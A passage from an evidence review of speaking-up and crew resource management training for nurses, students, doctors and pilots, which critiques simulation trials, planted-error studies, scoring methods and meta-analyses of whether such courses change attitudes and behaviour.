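| 7 | Medium | A nurse goes to take a blood sample for matching before a transfusion | 16 | 10 | 2 |
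| 8 | Medium | A nurse in a busy intensive care unit prepares a bag of blood alone | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| 4 | High | A doctor in the middle of a procedure orders a painkiller by name only | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | High | A doctor says "Give 5 of Lasix", a diuretic, without a unit | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | High | A nurse confuses two patients with similar names, one of them allergic to the drug | 15 | 2 | 11 |

In total, the students said nothing on 135 of 280 occasions and spoke up adequately on 91. At the end of the session, they rated themselves more likely to speak up.

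Silence became less common as the session went on, falling from 65 percent in the easy scenarios to 49 percent in the medium ones and 30 percent in the hard ones. Jeong and Kim believe that the students were learning through repetition. They may have been, but the scenarios also changed, and this clearly made a great difference, since the number of silent students ranged from two to 24 within the medium level alone. Randomizing the order of the scenarios for each student would have separated the two explanations. Students spoke up more often in the hard scenarios than in the medium ones, but the share of adequate responses was no higher. In the Lasix scenario, 21 students spoke up, and at least nine of them still ended with a patient safety incident.

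Many of the silent students may not have spotted the danger. To object to the baby's antibiotic, a student has to know that the dose is far too high, and the pacemaker case requires similar knowledge. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review of 26 studies, found that staff hesitate when they feel they know too little and that a clear-cut situation makes them more willing to speak up. Jeong and Kim did not distinguish students who missed a hazard from those who saw it and kept quiet. Some students admitted that they might have stayed silent in a real situation.

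There are other reasons to treat the counts with some caution. They were recorded during practice in the course, so they don't measure what the students could do afterwards, and there are no matching figures for the discussion group. One researcher did all the scoring, knew who was being trained, and used each mark to steer the simulation. Several scenarios involve checking with a colleague or asking for a missing dose, which is easier than opposing a superior who has already decided.

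### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should first check how many minutes each trainee will spend objecting out loud. In Hur and colleagues' 200-minute programme, nurses spent 35 minutes in the headset, only 25 of them in the two scenarios that called for a graded script. Debriefing took another 70 minutes. In a classroom course where two volunteers act out a scene for twenty colleagues, most people get no practice. But individual rehearsal is slow. Jeong and Kim could train at most four students a day in VR, and at that rate an airline with 400 first officers would need 100 days. An airline that can't spare the time should probably shorten the lecture before it cuts the rehearsal.

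The scenarios should come from the buyer's own work and differ from one another, since a trainee who catches a mixed-up blood sample may well miss a wrong dose. The superior should sometimes ignore the trainee, sometimes answer "Correcting" but carry on, and sometimes turn out to be right. If company policy lets a junior take over, trainees should practise doing so. Prompts help beginners, and Hur and colleagues added quiz-like cues to their exercises and removed the time limits. Later rounds of training should have time limits and no prompts. After each round, the instructor should ask what the trainee noticed, because someone who missed the hazard needs technical teaching rather than another rehearsal.

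One session is unlikely to be enough. Hur and colleagues recommend a booster within six weeks, a reasonable guess based on their questionnaire scores. A supplier should also be willing to return a few months later and run an exercise without telling trainees what it is about. Two people who don't know who has taken the course should score the exercise, and the buyer should see how many trainees said nothing.

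## Trials in which a superior makes a planted error

The most direct way to test a trained junior is with a planted error, in which an actor playing the superior makes a deliberate mistake and researchers record whether the trainee objects. Airlines used an early version in flight simulators, where captains pretended to be incapacitated on the final approach. *Excuse me* (O'Connor, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) reports that a quarter of the simulated aircraft crashed because the copilot failed to take over.

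Those flights measured how copilots behaved but did not test whether training could change that behavior. Most trials that use planted errors to evaluate training are in healthcare, where a mannequin can stand in for the patient.

### How researchers measure a challenge

Researchers in Alberta, Canada, staged an emergency for respiratory therapy students, who are learning to manage patients' breathing. A nurse tells the student that Dr. Anderson, an anaesthetist, needs help. Anderson is in the next room, making a third attempt to get a breathing tube into a patient. The patient's oxygen reading starts at 88 percent and falls towards 65 over the next minute. The student should get Anderson to stop and give the patient oxygen with a bag and mask. Anderson ignores the first challenge and answers the second with "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." The exercise ends when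 the student challenges Anderson a third time, or after three minutes.

The actor gives scripted replies so that every student meets the same resistance, because an actor who gives way early can make a timid student look bold. In Alberta one actor departed from the script with the first two students, and the researchers threw out both results. They also scored how overbearing each actor was, with questions such as whether the doctor skipped the introductions and pushed back aggressively.

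Actors following the same script still differ in ways that may affect how often they are challenged, such as gender. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, tested whether the superior's gender affected respiratory therapists' challenges in a simulated emergency. The median total of challenges was 11 when the anaesthetist was a woman and 4 when he was a man. If one group in a trial faces women and the other faces men, a difference that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

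Scoring rules differ considerably. In Alberta, a student succeeded only by making three explicit, direct challenges. That rule suits graded assertiveness, which is meant to produce persistence, but a student who objects twice and then gives in to "my responsibility" gets the same mark as one who never speaks. Several research groups instead use the six-point modified advocacy-inquiry score. The Alberta version of this score follows.

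| Score | What the trainee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | |
| 2 | Says something indirect | "Saturation is 88%" |
| 3 | Asks about the plan or suggests a backup | "Would you like to start bagging?" |
| 4 | Asks or suggests repeatedly and opens a discussion | "do you think we should pull out and try to bag" |
| 5 | Objects crisply, with advocacy and inquiry or another script | Says that the oxygen level is a safety issue |
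| 6 | Tries to take over, or goes past the doctor to call for help | Physically blocks the doctor from trying again |

A score of 2 is a hint, and a score of 3 is usually a polite question. A course could raise the average from 2 to 3, perhaps with a respectable effect size, without getting any trainee to challenge a superior. A buyer should ask how many trainees scored 5 or 6.

A trial's results also depend on how researchers combine several scores. *Crisis resource management improvement through intellectual questioning of authority*, a registered trial for 25 junior doctors, gives each participant six opportunities to challenge a superior, two to four weeks after the teaching. Its main measure is the participant's best response. A doctor who lets five errors pass and objects firmly to the sixth would therefore get the same score as one who objects firmly to all six, although a hospital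 would much prefer the second doctor.

Raters then have to decide what counts as a challenge. The Alberta researchers had three people watch the videos without knowing which training each student had received. At first, all three agreed on only 33 of the 50 students in the Anderson exercise, and they settled the rest by discussion and with help from a fourth rater. Deciding whether an objection is explicit evidently takes judgement, so raters who know who took the course could easily bias the result. In a group of 23 students, reclassifying two changes the success rate by almost nine percentage points.

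Even when the raters are blinded, trainees who have just had a class on speaking up can guess what the exercise is about when they meet a stubborn doctor doing something dangerous. If only the trained group guesses, the training will look better than it is, and if everyone guesses, both groups may do too well for a difference to show. Pian-Smith's trainees and the Alberta students both knew that the researchers were interested in speaking up, though the Alberta researchers made the doctor in a later exercise courteous so that students would not recognise the set-up.

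At two Ontario universities, an actor asked 44 anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it. The researchers had told the trainees that the actor was a real anaesthetist who had just joined their university's staff, so as far as they knew, they would have to work with this person again.

Unless a trial has a comparison group, the errors planted before and after the training should be equally easy to challenge. Chiu, Chen and colleagues ran a course for 153 medical students in Taiwan. One group faced an error that did not threaten the patient's life, had a personal debriefing, and then faced a life-threatening one. If more of those students objected the second time, the debriefing might have emboldened them, or the greater danger might have alarmed them more.

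### Qualified anaesthetists in Boston

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports one of the few randomized trials with experienced staff. Between 2008 and 2011, anaesthetists from five Boston institutions attended a compulsory crisis-management course that included a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and a simulated case. The case had three events that called for speaking up, one involving a surgeon, one a circulating nurse and one a fellow anaesthetist. Thirty-five of the anaesthetists took the workshop before the case, and 36 took it afterwards and so served as untrained controls.

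The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three events. Raemer and colleagues concluded that an educational intervention alone was ineffective for these doctors, but the results are too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. If half of each group had spoken up in one of the events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −23 to +23 percentage points, a range that includes a useful gain.

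These doctors were also fully trained, not juniors, and none of the three people they had to correct was their superior in the way a captain is a first officer's. The trial is good evidence that a short workshop doesn't transform how established specialists talk to colleagues. It is weaker evidence about trainees, who have more to fear from a superior but may have fewer settled habits.

The five obstacles that came up most often in the debriefings were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes about colleagues, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the expected repercussions. Familiarity was also among the five things that helped, presumably because correcting a friend is easier but also more awkward. Having a set way to speak up was another, so the doctors valued a script, even though those who had just learned one did not measurably outperform the rest. *A systematic review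 exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* reports that, as in Pian-Smith's study, the doctors were less likely to speak up to the nurse.

Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment*, found a similar result when they randomized nurses who cared for women during and after labour. Nurses who had simulation training scored no differently on speaking up than those who had not.

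### Interns who never faced a superior

O'Connor's study of Irish interns, the doctors shown films of senior physicians, did not test whether interns challenge their superiors, though it often appears alongside these trials as another failure. O'Connor and colleagues taught 110 interns in groups of six to twelve, with one 90-minute session per group. The session covered communication techniques from aviation, and the interns watched and discussed four filmed stories. They rated the session 4.35 out of 5.

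Scores on a knowledge test rose from 44 to 64 among the 45 interns who took it both times. The results for attitudes were less clear. Among the 46 interns who answered the questionnaire before and after, the score for speaking up to seniors rose from 2.97 to 3.20, but the change was not significant. In a comparison between separate groups of interns, the score rose significantly, from 2.79 to 3.27, but untrained controls scored 2.98 and did not differ significantly from either group.

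The researchers measured behaviour in two conversations with actors. In one, the intern had to tell a patient that the surgeon had begun a hernia operation on the wrong side. In the other, the intern had to tell a woman that her father had died unexpectedly during heart surgery. Trained interns averaged 21.0 points in the first conversation and 27.7 in the second, compared with 21.1 and 25.4 for untrained controls. Neither difference was significant. O'Connor and colleagues wanted to see whether the lessons carried over to other difficult conversations, and they define speaking up to include admitting one's errors. But neither exercise included a superior. The study shows that films and discussion didn't make interns better at breaking bad news, which the course had not explicitly taught. It doesn't show whether the interns would have challenged a consultant.

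O'Connor and colleagues attribute the lack of any effect partly to the session being short and including no practice or feedback. They may be right, but showing an effect from a longer course would have required a different test.

### Respiratory therapy students in Alberta

The Alberta trial, published in 2024, is a much closer test of persistence. It took place in 2022 at two technical institutes, one in the north of the province and one in the south. Students at both had classroom teaching on speaking up, including CUS. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of them to also play a computer simulation.

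In this game, an emergency doctor keeps dismissing the player's worries about a patient with severe asthma. To get the patient proper care, the player must choose increasingly firm responses, ending with "this is a safety issue". Players get feedback after each choice, can go back after a bad one, and can repeat the game as often as they like. *Integrating Virtual Simulation with Course Curriculum to Improve Patient Advocacy* (Violato, Witschen and Watson, 2022) had already reported encouraging early results from combining a game of this kind with classroom teaching for 34 students.

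About two weeks after the game, the students met Dr. Anderson. Months later, after a clinical placement, those who returned met a different doctor, who made a different mistake. The table shows how many students made the three required challenges.

| | Class and virtual simulation | Class only |
|---|---|---|
| First test, both schools | 18 of 23 | 19 of 27 |
| Northern school | 9 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
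| Southern school | 9 of 9 | 10 of 11 |
| Second test, both schools | 9 of 16 | 10 of 18 |
| Northern school | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Southern school | 5 of 5 | 5 of 7 |

The published article is easy to misread here. Its text gives 49 percent for the virtual simulation group and 51 percent for the class-only group, which makes the game look slightly harmful. Those are shares of the 37 students who succeeded. The figures a buyer needs are the shares of each group:

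18/23 − 19/27 = 78.3% − 70.4% = 7.9 percentage points.

The standard error of this difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck between trials of this size, is

√(0.783 × 0.217 / 23 + 0.704 × 0.296 / 27) ≈ 0.123, or 12.3 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −16 to +32 points.

The results are consistent with the game raising the success rate by 32 points, which would be a large benefit, or lowering it by 16, which would be a serious harm. "No significant difference" means only that this range also includes zero. Researchers would need about 470 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points, and this trial had 50 students in total.

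The trial measured what a game adds to a class. Both groups had been trained, so even a precise finding of no difference between them would not have shown that assertiveness training fails. At the southern school the game could hardly have added anything, since ten of the eleven class-only students succeeded without it.

The game may have affected what students said more than whether they persisted. In the first test, 17 of the 22 students who had played it used at least one part of CUS, against 13 of the 26 who had not, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Of the 30 students who used CUS, 27 succeeded, against 8 of the 18 who did not use it. Determination, rather than the script, could explain this success, because a student determined to challenge a doctor three times has more chances to use a CUS phrase than one who falls silent after a single question.

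In the second test, the groups' scores differed by less than one point, with an interval of about 33 points in either direction. Only three of the 34 students used any CUS wording. The others may have forgotten it, but the researchers suggest they may have thought CUS was for emergencies and chosen other words for a calmer situation. Either explanation would be a problem for an organisation that relies on everyone recognising the same phrases.

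The number of students who succeeded also fell, from 25 in the first test to 19 in the second, among the 34 who took both. The article reports this fall as significant (p = 0.04), apparently because of a mistake in the calculation. It used McNemar's test, which should compare the nine students who succeeded only the first time with the three who succeeded only the second time. That gives a p-value of about 0.15 by the exact method. The article's test statistic of 4.55 is what the formula produces if one instead enters the 16 students who succeeded twice and the six who failed twice. The fall may still be real, but the two tests also involved different errors and different doctors, so it can't be attributed simply to forgetting.

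### The difference between the schools

The largest difference in the trial was between southern and northern students, which nobody had planned to study. In the first test, 19 of 20 southern students succeeded (95 percent), compared with 18 of 30 northern students (60 percent). The southern students who succeeded also tended to do so faster, and the southern group asked fewer questions. The gap remained after the clinical placement, when 10 of 12 southern students and 9 of 22 northern students succeeded.

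The researchers later asked instructors at the southern school informally what might explain this. They learned that one instructor, who often ran simulations there, championed speaking up and had students practise it from the start of the programme. They found nobody in a similar role at the northern school. They argue that challenging a superior is an advanced skill, like placing a breathing tube, and that students need something close to individual coaching to learn it.

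This explanation is plausible. Years of practice with the same instructor give students much more training than one game does, and students who see a respected teacher reward objections may come to expect that other superiors will tolerate them. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they compared only two schools, to which students had not been randomly assigned. The schools could differ in admissions, other teaching or how they ran the exercise.

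The sex of the actors who played Anderson deserves more attention than it has received. Three men played the role at the northern school and three women at the southern one. The researchers discount this difference because earlier studies with the same scenario had found no effect of the doctor's sex, and they suspect that the danger to the patient overrides it. However, Pattni and colleagues found a large effect among respiratory therapists, also in a life-threatening emergency, and in the direction that would favour the southern students. But the raters judged two of the southern actors slightly more overbearing than one of the northern ones, which should have made the southern students' task harder. Some southern students also worked in pairs in the second test, which may have made them more willing to speak up.

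An organisation could still reasonably appoint a mentor, since giving the job to someone who already teaches costs little, but it shouldn't expect a gain of 35 points. A proper test would randomly assign mentors to some schools or training bases but not others, and send the same actors to all of them.

### Students who did not see the error

In the second Alberta test, a student at the bedside of a patient with a head injury had to check the ventilator, notice that the patient needed suction and deal with abnormal blood results. Meanwhile, a doctor was trying to fix a thin tube in the patient's artery. The doctor handled a sterile wire with dirty gloves, then put it on a non-sterile pad and reused it, and finally threw it in the garbage can and reached in to take it back. If the student objected, the doctor politely dismissed the first two challenges and gave way at the third.

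Five of the 34 students picked up on the gloves, six on the pad and 15 on the garbage can. Four students, all from the southern school, gently put their hands on the doctor's arms or hands to stop the wire from going back in.

The people rating the videos had expected to see students struggling to speak, but they saw students looking straight at the doctor, and even helping with the pad, with no sign that anything was wrong. In the debriefings, these students could not remember the breaches and insisted they had not noticed them. Almost all could explain why the doctor's actions were unsafe once someone described them. The researchers attributed this to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task fail to see something unexpected in plain view.

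The videos fit the students' explanation that they had not noticed the error, though some may have said this because it was less embarrassing than admitting they had kept quiet. The test therefore mixed students who missed the error with students who noticed it and said nothing, two possibilities that the NTSB also could not separate on Flight 173. Students had little to look at in the first test except Anderson and a falling number, so inattention may also explain part of the lower success in later tests.

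A lighter workload does not always make juniors more willing to challenge a superior. In an earlier Alberta experiment on obedience, respiratory therapy students who had less to think about were less willing to defy the superior. An intervention meant to encourage helpful defiance had no significant effect in that experiment either.

Even if researchers asked trainees afterwards whether they had noticed the error, they would still need to report the result for all trainees. A course that makes people more watchful may lead hesitant trainees to notice an error they would otherwise have missed. Because these trainees are less likely to speak up, comparing only those who noticed would make the course look worse than it was.

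### Trials that found a gain

The largest improvement was among nursing students who had to question a senior nurse about an injection site. *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* randomized them to prepare with either a paper case study or an interactive video, which stopped at certain points for them to choose a response and could be repeated. Both groups received material on the two-challenge rule three weeks before the test. Two assessors who did not know the students' groups judged that 36 of 44 students in the video group (82 percent) used the rule correctly, compared with 15 of 39 in the paper group (38 percent). The difference was 43 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 24 to 62.

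The difference is too large to be explained by chance or dropouts. The researchers assigned 46 students to each group, but two were missing from the video group and seven from the paper group. Even if the missing video students had all failed and the missing paper students had all succeeded, the success rates would have been 78 percent for the video group and 48 percent for the paper group.

A bigger problem is that the assessors required advocacy with inquiry, so a student who said "That's the wrong place, please stop" would have made a good challenge but might still have failed. The video group had practised the format the assessors were judging. The trial is therefore strong evidence that interactive practice teaches a script better than reading does, but it is less clear how many more students objected at all.

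The researchers also made the error easy to recognise. They checked that students had covered injections in earlier courses and sent everyone reading material on the subject beforehand. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether juniors speak up rather than what they know, but it means the 82 percent applies to juniors who have just revised the procedure their superior gets wrong.

Neither Hur and colleagues nor Jeong and Kim made a comparison of this kind in their 2025 studies of virtual reality.

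Friedman and colleagues also found a gain, even though the comparison group of anaesthesia trainees had received general teamwork training. This supports buying a course that teaches people how to object instead of one that covers teamwork in general. AHRQ's summary of the trial also suggests that such teaching may flatten hierarchies in emergencies, but the trainees learned to challenge a supervisor whose authority had not changed. A real supervisor could also push back for longer than a simulation lasts.

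In a Zurich study by Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), reported in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe*, two-person teams anaesthetised a mannequin twice in a row while an actor playing a doctor broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two rounds, 12 teams received information on hygiene. Another eight received the same information, thought about what stopped them from speaking up, and learned a simple procedure for doing it. Since all the teams had been reminded of the hygiene rules, any difference between the groups should reflect the lesson in speaking up rather than better knowledge of the rules.

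Nobody spoke up in the first round. In the second, those who had the extra lesson spoke up 13 percent more than the others. The summary gives no confidence interval and does not specify what the 13 percent is a share of. If it refers to people, it amounts to about two of the 16 in the trained teams. The second round directly followed the lesson, so participants almost certainly knew what it was testing. The experiment seems older than its publication date suggests, since *U can't touch this* (2017), a conference poster with almost the same title, dates from January of that year.

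The staff rated their confidence that they would speak up at 5.5 out of 7, although in the first round none of them had said anything to a doctor who broke the rules in front of them. The training did not change that rating.

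## What the pooled studies show about attitudes, behaviour and results

A trial with fifty students can easily miss a useful effect or show one that isn't there. To reduce this risk, a meta-analysis converts the results of many studies into effect sizes and averages them, usually giving larger studies more weight. A systematic review also collects studies by fixed rules, but may describe their results without averaging them.

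One of the two main meta-analyses of CRM training found a much larger effect on behaviour than on attitudes, and the other found large effects on both. These pooled averages give little support to the common summary that training changes attitudes more reliably than behaviour, which would lead an employer to expect juniors who agree after a course that captains sometimes need correcting but still don't correct them.

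### Early reviews of CRM

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pools 16 evaluations of CRM courses. Trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5, and the courses had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. O'Connor and colleagues also ask researchers to report their data more rigorously so that others can calculate effect sizes, which suggests that some evaluators had left out the figures needed. Evaluators with disappointing results may be less inclined to print full statistics, in which case the averages from the 16 studies are too high.

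A high average can be imprecise if the studies behind it are few or disagree. Suppose three studies measure attitudes and find effects of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, while three others measure behaviour and find 0.1, 0.6 and 2.8. The averages are 0.93 for attitudes and 1.17 for behaviour. If each study counts equally, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.3 for attitudes and from about −2.4 to 4.7 for behaviour. Without the study that found 2.8, the average for behaviour would be 0.35.

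In this invented case, the common summary would be right if "more reliably" meant we can be more confident that attitudes improved at all. But the results don't show that attitudes improved more than behaviour, even though only the interval for attitudes excludes zero. The interval for behaviour extends well beyond the one for attitudes in both directions, so behaviour could have improved far more than attitudes or far less.

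O'Connor and colleagues call the effects on attitudes and behaviour large, but readers cannot tell from that label alone which effect is larger or which is more certain.

Two earlier reviews described studies without averaging their results. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team training in the skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation and concluded that it generally improved learning and behaviour. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power, and found mixed results for learning and behaviour, both between and within industries. Kirkpatrick's scheme counts attitudes as part of learning, so the later review offers little support for treating them as the outcome that training reliably improves.

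### Hospital courses

*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 evaluations of CRM-type courses in acute hospital care. Staff rated the courses 4.25 out of 5. The courses improved knowledge by 1.05 standard deviations and behaviour by 1.25, but attitudes by only 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person's attitude score would be higher than those of about 59 percent of untrained people.

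At face value, this reverses the common summary, since the courses had a large effect on staff behaviour but little effect on their attitudes. The abstract gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so a buyer shouldn't treat 1.25 as exact. O'Dea and colleagues also found too little evidence to judge long-term effects. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation*, a later review that relies on their analysis, sensibly describes the effect on knowledge and behaviour as short-term.

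Both meta-analyses cover teamwork courses in general. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) comes closer to graded assertiveness. It found 11 studies, with 1,299 participants, that taught nurses or nursing students to speak up about medical errors, and pooled nine of them, with 804 participants. Trained nurses improved their speaking-up behaviour by 0.58 compared with control groups, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 1.03. This is the most useful pooled result on behaviour for someone buying the training, because it concerns speaking up rather than teamwork in general, uses control groups and has an interval that excludes zero.

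Nurses spoke up 38 percent of the time before training and 78 percent afterwards. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, repetition may account for part of the rise.

The controlled result suggests a smaller gain. Imagine that nurses' readiness to speak up follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold speaks. If 38 percent are above it, the threshold lies about 0.31 standard deviations above the average nurse. Training that moves everyone up by 0.58 puts the average nurse 0.27 above the threshold. The share who speak up is then

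Φ(0.58 − 0.31) = Φ(0.27) ≈ 61 percent,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The gain is 23 points, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 5 and 38 points. This model is crude, and the two pooled results may not come from the same studies. Still, a hospital would be safer planning for a gain of 23 points than one of 40.

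A hospital also can't assume that its own nurses start at 38 percent, because the interval for that figure runs from 14 to 68 percent, compared with 70 to 85 percent after training. The nurses in different studies must have started from very different levels, or faced errors that were much easier or harder to challenge. Even at the 78 percent reached after training, nurses would stay silent more than one time in five.

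The effect on nurses' attitudes is less clear. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that attitudes and confidence "varied markedly" between the tests before and after training, but not whether they rose or fell. AHRQ, summarising the review, states that training significantly improved behaviour but not attitudes or confidence. These statements could both be true if attitudes rose in the control groups as well as among trained nurses, or if they rose in only some studies. If AHRQ is right, the results for nurses are the reverse of the common summary that training improves attitudes but not behaviour.

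| | O'Connor and colleagues | O’Dea and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | CRM courses | CRM-type courses in acute hospital care | Speaking up about medical errors, for nurses and nursing students |
| Studies pooled | 16 | 20 | 9 |
| Effect on attitudes | Large | 0.22 | Unclear |
| Effect on behaviour | Large | 1.25 | 0.58 (0.14 to 1.03) |
| What "behaviour" covers | Teamwork in general | Teamwork in general | Speaking up |

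### Why the two effects are hard to compare

The effect sizes for attitudes and behaviour are not in the same units, because researchers divide each result by its own standard deviation. An effect of 1.25 on behaviour is therefore not necessarily almost six times as large a change as an effect of 0.22 on attitudes. Suppose a course raises the average score by 0.2 points on an attitude questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and by 2.5 points on a behaviour checklist scored from 0 to 20, with a standard deviation of 2. The effect sizes are 0.22 and 1.25, but the gains are 5 percent of the questionnaire's range and 12.5 percent of the checklist's. As a share of the range, the behaviour gain is two and a half times as large as the attitude gain.

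Checklist scores can have a small spread for reasons unrelated to training. If the checklist lists the exact phrases a course teaches, nearly all untrained people will score close to the bottom. Scoring whole teams narrows the spread further. If a team's score is the average of four members who vary independently, the standard deviation is half that of individual scores, so the same average change produces twice the effect size.

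Attitude questionnaires have a different problem because many people score near the top before training. The Zurich staff who let a doctor break hygiene rules, for example, were already confident that they would speak up. A course can't raise high scores much, so a small effect on attitudes may only mean that most staff already agreed that juniors should object to mistakes.

The results also depend on which attitude the questionnaire covers. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, reviewed 34 studies. In one, medical students in South Korea reported more confidence in speaking up about colleagues' errors after a course on patient safety, but their confidence in speaking up about senior doctors' errors stayed low. In another, nursing students in the United States gained confidence from a course, but their view of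 how hard it is to speak up to people with more authority did not change significantly. An average score across all such questions could improve even if trainees were as wary of their superiors as before.

Workshops in Iran had a similar result. They improved nurses' ratings of how openly staff communicated, but did not significantly improve their ratings of whether the hospital responded to errors without punishing people. The nurses may have had good reason not to change that view, because a workshop for nurses does not alter how managers treat mistakes.

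People can also change what they do while still finding it unpleasant. Jones and colleagues describe an exercise that required American medical students on hospital placements to speak up and try to correct or improve one situation. All of them completed it, although 86 percent found speaking up difficult and 12 students reported negative reactions. Jones and colleagues criticise the organisers for saying too little about the ethics of forcing students to do this and about how they protected them. Students could presumably pick a fairly safe situation, and the exercise doesn't show that they would speak up again if it weren't required. But it does suggest that employers need not wait for juniors to feel comfortable before expecting them to object.

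### What the reviews count as behaviour

None of these averages measures challenges to superiors alone. Researchers use even the narrower term "speaking up" loosely. *Defining speaking up in the healthcare system* covers 294 articles that mentioned speaking up for patient safety or a similar idea. Only 58 focused on it, and only 43 defined it.

In studies of CRM, better behaviour can mean clearer briefings or a more sensible division of work, and speaking up may be only one of many questions. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* includes a course for a children's heart unit, where staff felt more able to work as a resuscitation team and more likely to tell its leader about inappropriate treatment. Telling the leader would be a challenge, but the staff were only predicting that they would do it. The reviewers graded this evidence C, on a scale where A is best.

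*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* lists five of its 14 studies as showing an improvement in "questioning, challenging, reporting or speaking up", but these results are also weaker than they first appear. In a randomized trial, staff who had learned teamwork asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often in a simulated resuscitation. In another study, nurses who had watched videos of senior staff encouraging them to speak up scored higher on a survey and on individual lists of their behaviours. The third found a better teamwork climate in an emergency department but did not report the questions on speaking up separately. The fourth found that staff reported more concerns about unprofessional conduct over three years, which is different from confronting the person.

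The fifth was the error-reporting study in which staff who attended more sessions changed more. It found no significant overall change in attitudes or behaviour, and the reviewers list it under both improved and mixed results. The count of "five studies improved" therefore does not mean that juniors in all five studies challenged their superiors.

Jones and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger set of 34 studies. Most had inconclusive results, and the vast majority measured either perceptions or speaking up in simulations and classrooms. Some researchers reported that perceptions had improved after a course without having measured them beforehand. In one of the better comparisons, a randomized simulation trial, anaesthesia trainees and nurses were more likely to speak up after assertiveness training than after general team training. That agrees with Friedman and colleagues' result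 for anaesthesia trainees.

Much of the nursing research relies on self-report. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Assertiveness educational interventions for nursing students and nurses*, reviewed 14 studies from 2012 to 2022, most of which measured speaking up this way. Nurses who have just spent several hours learning to speak up have an obvious reason to say they now do. Chen and colleagues drew on much the same research, so part of their pooled effect of 0.58 may come from nurses' descriptions of their own behaviour.

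The reviews give more consistent advice about teaching. Lee, Kim and their co-authors found mixed results overall, but they found that chances to practise helped nurses speak up. Chen and colleagues recommend structured content, several teaching methods and enough time. A script also has to be short enough to use. Jones and colleagues describe a course that gave social work students a wallet card with six steps for difficult conversations. The students found the card useful but the steps too difficult to follow in practice.

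Several reviewers doubt that teaching alone can change such deep-rooted behaviour. They may be right, but their agreement partly reflects shared studies, so a buyer shouldn't count each review as separate evidence. Jones and colleagues and the review of 14 healthcare studies both rely on the same imprecise Boston trial of qualified anaesthetists, and both include the Irish interns who never faced a superior.

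### Where the common summary goes wrong

The summary is wrong as a general rule about training, though it fits courses that consist mainly of persuasion, like the attitude training that Smith-Jentsch and colleagues tested on college students. The 2008 meta-analysis found large effects on both attitudes and behaviour. In hospital CRM courses, the estimated effect on behaviour is much larger than the effect on attitudes, and the pooled trials with nurses show a gain in speaking up that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in attitudes are small in hospitals, unclear among nurses and weakest on questions about authority. A fairer summary is that courses with practice usually improve how people perform in exercises soon afterwards, and can do so without making them less afraid of their superiors.

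A rise in attitude scores, or the lack of one, is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy a supplier's course. These scores can improve while juniors stay silent.

### Results beyond the classroom

Very few researchers have followed trainees back to work. In *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses*, Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) sorted 21 studies published from 1981 to 2020 by Kirkpatrick's levels, and a study could count at more than one level.

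| Level | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|
| Reactions | 5 of 21 |
| Learning | 21 of 21 |
| Behaviour | 2 of 21 |
| Results for nurses | 1 of 21 |
| Results for patients | 0 of 21 |

These reviewers still conclude that training can improve nurses' assertiveness or speaking-up behaviour. Only two studies were at the behaviour level, so much of the support must come from measures they classed as learning.

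The evidence may be thin partly because reviewers long concentrated on what helps people to communicate assertively and what stops them. Earlier reviews had already covered both when *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students* (2017) appeared. Knowing why nurses stay silent is useful for designing a course, but it doesn't show whether the course works.

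The CRM reviews have the same gap. In 2001, Salas and colleagues could not determine whether CRM made airlines safer, and many of the evaluations they reviewed had not collected data at several levels. The 2006 review added other industries and reached the same conclusion about safety. According to the review, researchers needed a mandate, access to data and more resources, which suggests the obstacles were partly organisational. It is very hard for outsiders to find out whether training works at an airline or hospital that does not share its incident records. In 2014, O'Dea and colleagues still found too little evidence of any effect on patients.

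Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic in *Saving Lives*, a meta-analysis of team training in healthcare. Trainees improved at all four levels, with effects between 0.37 and 0.89. The analysis also supported a chain in which training improves learning, learning changes behaviour at work, and the new behaviour improves results. If the chain holds, better scores on a knowledge test or attitude questionnaire are at least a step towards safer care.

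Their analysis covers a much wider range of courses than the reviews of speaking up, which may be why they found enough studies to report an effect on results. That range also makes it hard to tell whether assertiveness training contributed to the effect, since briefings or checklists taught in the same course could account for all of it.

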